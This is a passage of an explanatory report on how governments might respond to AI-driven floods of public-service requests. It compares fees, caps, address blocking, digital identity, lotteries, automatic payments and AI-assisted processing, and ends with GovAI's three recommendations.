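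A worker facing a tribunal fee could do a similar calculation, but has only one case. A company with 1,000 cases, each with a 50% chance of success, can count on winning about 500, and the refunds and earnings from those will cover the charges on the rest. The worker has no other cases to offset a loss, may not have the money for the fee, and usually knows less about the odds. A charge that a company can treat as an ordinary business cost may therefore stop an individual from bringing a case.

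If the payout is only £300, the company earns £90 and needs a 94% chance of winning, so it will reject nearly all such cases. Customers can still complain to the ombudsman themselves for free, but some use these companies precisely because they wouldn't manage it alone. Companies may also pass the charge on by taking a larger share of the payout.

Chatbots could make charges on intermediaries less effective. A homeowner who can get an objection written for free doesn't need a firm. A claims company could also give its clients AI-written complaints to send in their own names, so that the ombudsman never learns of its involvement. Some of the rise in other Dutch objections in 2026 might come from chatbot users, but higher valuations could explain the rise just as well.

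### Blocks and caps

In a much quicker measure, Japanese authorities blocked some submissions by internet address during a public consultation on the country's energy plan. Schmitz and colleagues don't report how many comments this stopped or how many people it shut out by mistake.

An internet address usually identifies a connection rather than a person. Everyone in an office may share one, as may many customers of a mobile network. Someone determined to send hundreds of comments can switch addresses with cheap software, so blocking is most useful against a careless sender who uses one connection. Wrongly blocking someone may do less harm in a consultation than in a benefits office if somebody else has made the same point, but the blocked person still loses the chance to be heard.

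Tests meant to tell people from software have similar problems. Australia's information commissioner suggests that agencies could put such a test on an online request form, but they can't legally require people to use the form, so a program could send an email instead. Schmitz and colleagues add that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles on websites, no longer reliably identify humans. Washington state changed its law to let agencies refuse requests that they believe a bot generated, although an official would still have to recognise such a request.

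A cap on requests per person avoids the need to detect AI. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, which publishes research papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in November. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. That is slower than the roughly 3% a month implied by submissions doubling in two years, but one month is too little to judge by. Co-authors can get round the cap by taking turns to submit.

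### How the measures compare

| Measure | Speed | Effect on number | Effect on length | Legality | Who bears the cost | Would better AI defeat it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British tribunal fees | Two and a half years | Down 66–70% | None shown | Struck down | Claimants, especially with small claims | No, someone still has to pay |
| Australian request fee | Dropped after six months | Never tested | None likely | Needed a new law | Journalists, researchers and campaigners | No |
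| Australian 40-hour limit | Dropped after six months | Never tested | Would limit staff time per request | Needed a new law | People with complex requests | Perhaps, by splitting requests |
| Dutch reform of firms' payments | Main effect after two years | Firms' objections down 86% since 2023, partly for other reasons | None shown | Needed a new law, which objectors challenged | Firms and owners who relied on them | Partly, if owners use chatbots instead |
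| Ombudsman's charge on firms | In force since April 2025 | Unclear | None likely | In force | Firms and possibly their clients | Partly, for the same reason |
| Japanese address blocking | During the consultation | Not reported | None | Depends on the duty to accept comments | Anyone sharing a blocked address | Yes, quite easily |
| arXiv's monthly cap | Immediate | Submissions still rose | None | A private body sets its own rules | Prolific authors | Partly, through other people's accounts |

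The quickest of these measures have the least evidence behind them, and the ones followed by large falls in volume took years to introduce or to show a clear effect. Raising an existing fee would be quicker, but many of the services most at risk of flooding are free, and in many places it is illegal to charge people to apply for welfare.

Requests became longer or more complex in nine out of ten of GovAI's cases, and none of the fees, limits or channel closures clearly shortens them. A fee can offset longer requests only by reducing their number. If each request takes twice as long to process, an office has to turn away half of them to return to its old workload.

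Members of the Dutch Tweede Kamer asked whether the government had considered a word limit for property-tax objections. Better AI would help people comply with such a limit, since a chatbot can shorten a letter as easily as lengthen it. But a complicated case may need more space.

mySociety argues that a body that has to ration its attention should choose its criteria openly, so that it doesn't favour people with more resources by accident. Britain's information commissioner, for example, gives priority to freedom-of-information complaints with a wider public benefit. Officials would still have to read enough of each complaint to judge that.

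No one has measured the results of GovAI's 14 friction cases. To judge them, researchers would need submission volumes from before and after each measure, and an estimate of how many people with valid claims gave up.

### Cutting what people can gain

Governments can also reduce *V* by paying less, or narrow eligibility so that fewer people can expect to succeed. Schmitz and colleagues cite the American welfare reforms of the 1990s as an example of such changes reducing demand. They think this approach will still work as AI improves, because a chatbot can't help anyone get money that the law no longer offers. A government may also make such cuts for purely financial reasons, if it budgeted for low take-up and many more entitled people start to claim.

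Benefit cuts would have to be very large to offset the lower cost of applying. In the earlier example of a refused €400 benefit, the woman had a one-in-four chance of success and AI reduced the cost of appealing to €30. The government would have to cut the benefit to below €120 before an appeal was no longer worth the cost to her, and everyone who receives the benefit without dispute would also lose more than €280.

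Tighter rules may not reduce the work either, at least at first, because people who lose a benefit have a reason to challenge the decision. Wolf expects Germany's welfare reforms to bring more cases to Hesse's social courts.

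## Evidence on handling more requests

The simplest alternative to deterring requests is to hire more staff, but an office may not be able to fill the jobs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in Britain, aims to respond to 80% of data protection complaints within 90 days. It managed 84.8% in 2023/24 but only 30% the year after. According to Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit*, the ICO blamed rising demand and vacancies it couldn't fill.

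Staffing has to keep up with how long requests take to process as well as how many arrive. The hypothetical office that could process 1,000 requests a month would need 37% more staff if it received 20% more requests and each took 20% longer. Schmitz and colleagues focus instead on redesigning services and using AI to process requests. They support both mainly with precedent and theory, but other researchers have measured the effects of several of these methods.

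### Forms that software can check

A structured form has separate fields for facts, such as a rent figure or a date, so that software can compare the answers with official records. If everything matches, the software can settle the request without an official. Length limits on each field also stop a chatbot from turning a two-line answer into 20 pages.

In a 2022 working paper, Goodman, Lim, Sacerdote and Whitten simulated a system in which the US tax authority fills in people's returns, using the previous year's return and the reports it already receives from employers and banks. They estimated that between 41% and 48% of the returns would have been accurate. The method worked less well for people with higher incomes or more dependants.

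The simulation also suggested that 12 million people who hadn't filed a return were owed refunds worth $9 billion, or about $750 each. Automatic returns could save a lot of work, but the government would also have to pay refunds that people currently leave unclaimed.

This approach suits tax because other organisations report most of the facts. A rent dispute may depend on something that no database records, such as why a claimant can't move to a cheaper flat. The form then needs a free-text box, and if it also accepts attachments, the claimant can still submit the 20 pages as a PDF.

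### Paying without an application

If the state already knows who qualifies for a benefit, it can pay them without an application, so there is no form for a chatbot to fill in or for the office to read.

Massachusetts once did something similar by automatically enrolling people who qualified for free health insurance but didn't choose a plan. The economists Shepard and Wagner found that when the state stopped, enrolment fell by 33%, even though choosing a plan was a small chore. Young, healthy and poorer people were the most likely to miss out. A state that made the opposite change might see enrolment rise by about half, and it would have to pay for the extra members.

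Automatic payment depends on complete and accurate records. In the Indonesian trial, home visits apparently missed some poor households that applied once they could. A service would still need to let such people apply, and officials would still have to handle disputes about wrong amounts.

### Digital identity

Schmitz and colleagues say that more than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity. They want governments to use it to fill in details the state already knows and to enforce limits on requests per person. Without reliable identification, someone can get round a limit by opening another email account.

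Like any limit per person, identity checks work only if a few people send many of the requests, and a claims company with 1,000 clients can file under 1,000 genuine identities. The checks also don't make requests shorter. South Korea has a mandatory digital identity system, yet Schmitz and colleagues list its online civil courts as a case of purely qualitative flooding. One case can't show whether identity checks kept the number of claims down, but they evidently didn't prevent long or complicated ones.

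Identity checks appear in GovAI's paper both as friction and as part of service redesign. They can be either, depending on how many people can complete them. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2019 that 48% of people who tried to sign up for GOV.UK Verify, the government's online identity service, succeeded. The government had forecast 90%. Only 38% of people claiming Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, managed to prove their identity through Verify.

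Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar tested stricter checks in a randomised trial covering about 15 million recipients of subsidised food in the Indian state of Jharkhand. Requiring a biometric check did not by itself reduce the amount of food lost before reaching recipients, but people who hadn't previously registered an official ID received 10% less.

Newer systems may do better than these two. An office can also keep a telephone or paper route for people who fail the online check. But its staff then have to confirm identities by hand, and people trying to evade a limit may switch to that route.

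### Choosing which requests come first

An office that can't deal with everything promptly can still be open about what it deals with first. The ICO does this for complaints about how public bodies handle freedom-of-information requests. It considers factors such as whether a case involves a lot of public money or could significantly affect vulnerable people (ICO, 2023). It aimed to fast-track 15–20% of cases and allocate them to staff within four weeks. In its original proposal, it also promised to complete 90% of all cases within six months (ICO, 2022).

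According to the ICO's *Prioritisation framework for handling FOI/EIR complaints*, people who responded to its consultation generally supported the plan, but more of them opposed than supported taking the type of requester into account.

Local Government Lawyer reports that these complaints rose by more than 40% in 2025/26, to over 10,000. In March 2026 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the ICO would continue to look for ways to prioritise them. In May the ICO published guidance for public bodies on AI-generated requests, some of which misquote legislation or need a lot of clarification (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*).

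A priority rule changes who waits but doesn't add capacity. Suppose an office receives 10,000 complaints a year and can close 8,000. If it closes 2,000 priority cases straight away, it can close only 6,000 of the 8,000 ordinary cases. A quarter of the ordinary cases then remain open at the end of the year, compared with a fifth if the office had treated all cases alike.

Who assigns the priority also matters. Claimants at Germany's social courts can ask for an urgent ruling themselves, and urgent applications rose almost five times as fast as ordinary claims in 2025. The ICO's fast track is harder to overload because staff decide which complaints go on it. However, a chatbot that knows the criteria could mention vulnerable people in every complaint.

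### The British Academy's lottery

Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded research grants of up to £10,000 by lottery among the applications its fellows judge good enough. It hoped this would save applicants and assessors time.

More people have applied since the British Academy introduced its lottery. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the total pool of applicants grew by about 70%, and that the most recent round attracted over 1,100 applications, up from about 600 before the lottery. In a conference paper on how the lottery affected who applied, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's others and found about 500 additional applicants a year.

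This is good evidence that the lottery itself increased demand. In the submission model, it probably raised *p* for researchers who thought they could write a good application but not one of the very best. The lottery also seems to have broadened the range of applicants. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders.

Assessors still have to read every application. With 70% more applications, the total reading time falls only if each one takes at least 41% less time than before. The Academy's partners say the burden on reviewers has fallen, but the Academy gives no figure for hours saved. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that rejected applicants also accept the result more readily.

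A lottery also gives applicants less reason to use AI to perfect an application that is already good enough. But chatbots could help more people reach the threshold. About 60% do now. If that rose to 80% and the number of grants stayed the same, each qualifying applicant's chance would fall by a quarter. A benefits office can't use a lottery if the law requires it to pay everyone who qualifies.

### AI in processing

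Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments already use AI to sort incoming requests, draft standard letters and handle routine cases. AI also suits public consultations, where somebody has to read thousands of answers and count the arguments in them. The British government's tool, Consult, suggests themes and then sorts the responses into them. In 2025 the government reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Reading that many responses at a minute each would take one person more than 800 hours.

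In an earlier Scottish trial, officials also reviewed all of the roughly 2,000 responses, and their disagreements with the tool made very little difference to how the themes ranked. This suggests that the tool can find the most common views, but it is weaker evidence that the tool catches unusual ones. If a single resident mentions that a proposed building site floods, the tool could miss that comment and still rank every theme correctly.

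AI can also help staff answer correspondence. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company, some of whom had an AI system that suggested replies. The system increased the number of problems those workers solved per hour by 15% on average. The same gain would let the hypothetical office process 1,150 requests a month, just enough to handle 20% more requests, but not if they were also longer. Current models might help more than the system in that study, which is several years old, but a disputed benefit claim is harder than most customer queries.

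Some American agencies use AI on a much larger scale. Georgetown University's Beeck Center reports that a unit of the agency that runs the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid uses about 250 AI models and 500 staff to help review 4 to 5 million claims a day. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims a day per staff member, so people can examine only a tiny fraction of them. The Beeck Center complains that such systems look for fraud and exceptions instead of helping eligible people.

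### The same complaint in different words

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested what happens when AI makes the decision. He had language models rewrite each of 1,000 American consumer finance complaints in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. He instructed the models to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

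GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about whether to award money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. For Jev, a system that gives a probability for each remedy, the figure was 2.6–3.3%, depending on the set of rewrites. If the two GPT models had awarded money at random at the same overall rates, their decisions would have differed about 16% and 20% of the time, respectively.

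The systems also responded at least 49 times as strongly to changes in relevant facts as to changes in style. Styles associated with older, better-educated and higher-status writers did slightly better, but no group gained more than half a percentage point in its chance of receiving money.

Some of the rewrites changed a fact. Two other AI models checked a sample, and one flagged material changes in 3.3% of versions and the other in 11.7%. But GPT-4o-mini's decisions still varied almost as much after Priest excluded the flagged versions.

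Having AI first rewrite every complaint in one plain style removed about 90% of GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social status, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps. It did not make either system's decisions on individual complaints clearly more consistent.

Priest tested older and smaller models than agencies can now buy, and he didn't compare them with human officials, who may also treat similar cases differently. Still, this inconsistency could make flooding worse. For about one complaint in seven, at least one of the 36 versions led GPT-4o-mini to a different decision about money. If a public body let people resubmit freely, someone who lost could ask a chatbot for another version and try again. (Digital identity could help here, by showing that the requests came from the same person.)

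### Testing and legal limits

Officials have little evidence for comparing AI agents before buying one. Rystrøm and colleagues, who include Schmitz, looked for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI) that used realistic public-sector work, broke it into linked steps, and reported cost and fairness as well as accuracy. None of the roughly 1,300 papers they examined met all these criteria. Only 1.9% of the benchmarks reported fairness, and just one reported both cost and fairness.

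Agents might still do the work well, even though there is no suitable benchmark. An agency could test an agent on its own past cases, provided that it also checked whether the original decisions were right. Skipping such tests can cause serious harm. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software, though not a language model, to accuse people of fraud automatically. The state later reviewed 22,427 of those fraud findings and found that 93% were wrong.

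Keeping staff involved doesn't remove the risk. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), an American think tank, argues that AI tools for summarising policies and determining eligibility can make decisions worse, make work more stressful and place more responsibility on individual employees. An official who has to approve 200 AI recommendations a day may have little time to question any of them.

European data protection law limits what an agency can automate. People generally have a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. Governments can legislate exceptions, with safeguards. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so an agency's decision may still count as automated if the official reviewing it nearly always agrees with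 the software.

German law lets benefit authorities issue fully automatic decisions when there is no reason for an official to look at the individual case. This could cover simple approvals but is unlikely to cover a 50-page objection. Britain relaxed its rules on automated decisions in 2025 but kept tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as the health records that disability benefits depend on.

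### The argument for redesign

Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, warns that many governments will consider adding more CAPTCHAs and in-person requirements in response to flooding. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that this would be "tragic", because it treats legitimate needs and broken services as an attack. He thinks governments should redesign services around AI agents. Within five years, he thinks, almost any public service, even a building permit, could take a minute from start to finish.

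This is a forecast, and Ilves acknowledges that even the leading countries still have a long way to go. He says Estonia and Singapore have automated services that only apply fixed rules. But even Estonia wouldn't automate permission for a pavement café today, because officials have to judge photographs and risks. He also argues that governments need automation whether or not requests increase, since many public employees are approaching retirement.

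TNO recommends structured forms, digital identity, standard data formats, and payments that don't require an application. It is more cautious about using AI to process requests, warning of bias, decisions that officials can't explain, and dependence on one supplier. TNO wrote its article with Schmitz, so its agreement with GovAI is not independent support.

New America, an American think tank, warned in a February 2026 report that making services easier to use will bring in more requests. It argues that AI "acts less like a labor-saving device and more like a demand machine", as quoted in Route Fifty's *AI Risks Creating a ‘Demand Machine’ for Governments, Report Warns* (2026). Mai-Ling Garcia, a co-author, told Route Fifty that washing machines didn't free people from laundry, because people bought more clothes.

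Kleiman, Gordon and Garcia (2025), in *Making AI Work for the Public*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary city that introduces a chatbot for booking bulky waste collections. Requests surge overnight, but the city has the same crews and routes, so residents wait longer. Kleiman and colleagues recommend forecasting the extra demand, testing whether the service can cope and moving staff and money before the launch. According to a summary in GL Solutions' *Looming AI Challenge*, the later report adds that agencies should set targets for response times and decide in advance where a person must use judgement.

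This advice complicates the case for redesign, because a service that takes one minute to use has an even lower *C* than a difficult service used with a chatbot's help. A redesign that doubled the hypothetical office's capacity to 2,000 requests a month would still leave it falling behind if requests rose from 950 to more than 2,000. Boston's app and the British Academy's lottery both brought in more requests, and applications to the Academy nearly doubled.

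Cost and delay are the usual objections, and Schmitz and colleagues accept that the largest projects can take decades. Kleiman and colleagues quote Boston's chief innovation officer, Santi Garces, who considers the cost of large software products "utterly misaligned with public sector budgeting realities". Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, puts more of the blame on government itself, particularly its rigid hierarchies, isolated departments and excessive caution about risk. Better AI alone wouldn't fix these problems.

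### GovAI's three recommendations

Schmitz and colleagues recommend three steps that governments can take now. One is to audit which services are most exposed, for instance with their risk matrix. An audit is cheap and could stop a government from spending its redesign budget on the wrong service. But the matrix is untested, and an audit doesn't add capacity. The audit would be more useful if offices also recorded the staff time spent on each request, because that would capture qualitative flooding.

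They also recommend adding digital identity to the most exposed services where feasible. This should work best against people who send many requests under different names, as might happen in a consultation. But the services GovAI considers most exposed include court claims and tax returns, where people already have to identify themselves. A taxpayer normally files one return a year, and a court can't refuse to hear a valid claim just because the person has filed others. For these services, the main benefit of digital identity would be filling in known details automatically, which helps much more with a tax return than with a legal argument.

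The remaining recommendation is for governments to commission legal reviews of their possible responses, covering fees, closed channels and AI in processing. This seems the easiest to justify, because a government can learn early from a review that it needs new legislation or a different plan. Britain charged unlawful tribunal fees for four years before the Supreme Court struck them down, and Australia spent months on a bill it later dropped.

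None of the three directly shortens a long submission. A legal review could at least settle whether an office may set a word limit or return a 200-page complaint and ask for a summary. American federal courts already require a "short and plain statement" of a claim, but German judges must respect a constitutional right to be heard. mySociety suggests sorting requests in ways that encourage people to be clear, accurate and concise. Software that summarises briefs and checks citations could also save reading time, but a judge would still be responsible for anything it missed.

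The recommendations also do not remove the cost of paying more valid claims. Suppose one million people are entitled to a benefit worth £1,000 a year and 70% of them claim it, so payments total £700 million. If chatbots raise take-up to 90%, payments will rise to £900 million, however cheaply the office processes the claims. An audit could give ministers that figure in advance, but they would still have to find another £200 million or cut each payment by about 22% to stay within the original budget.
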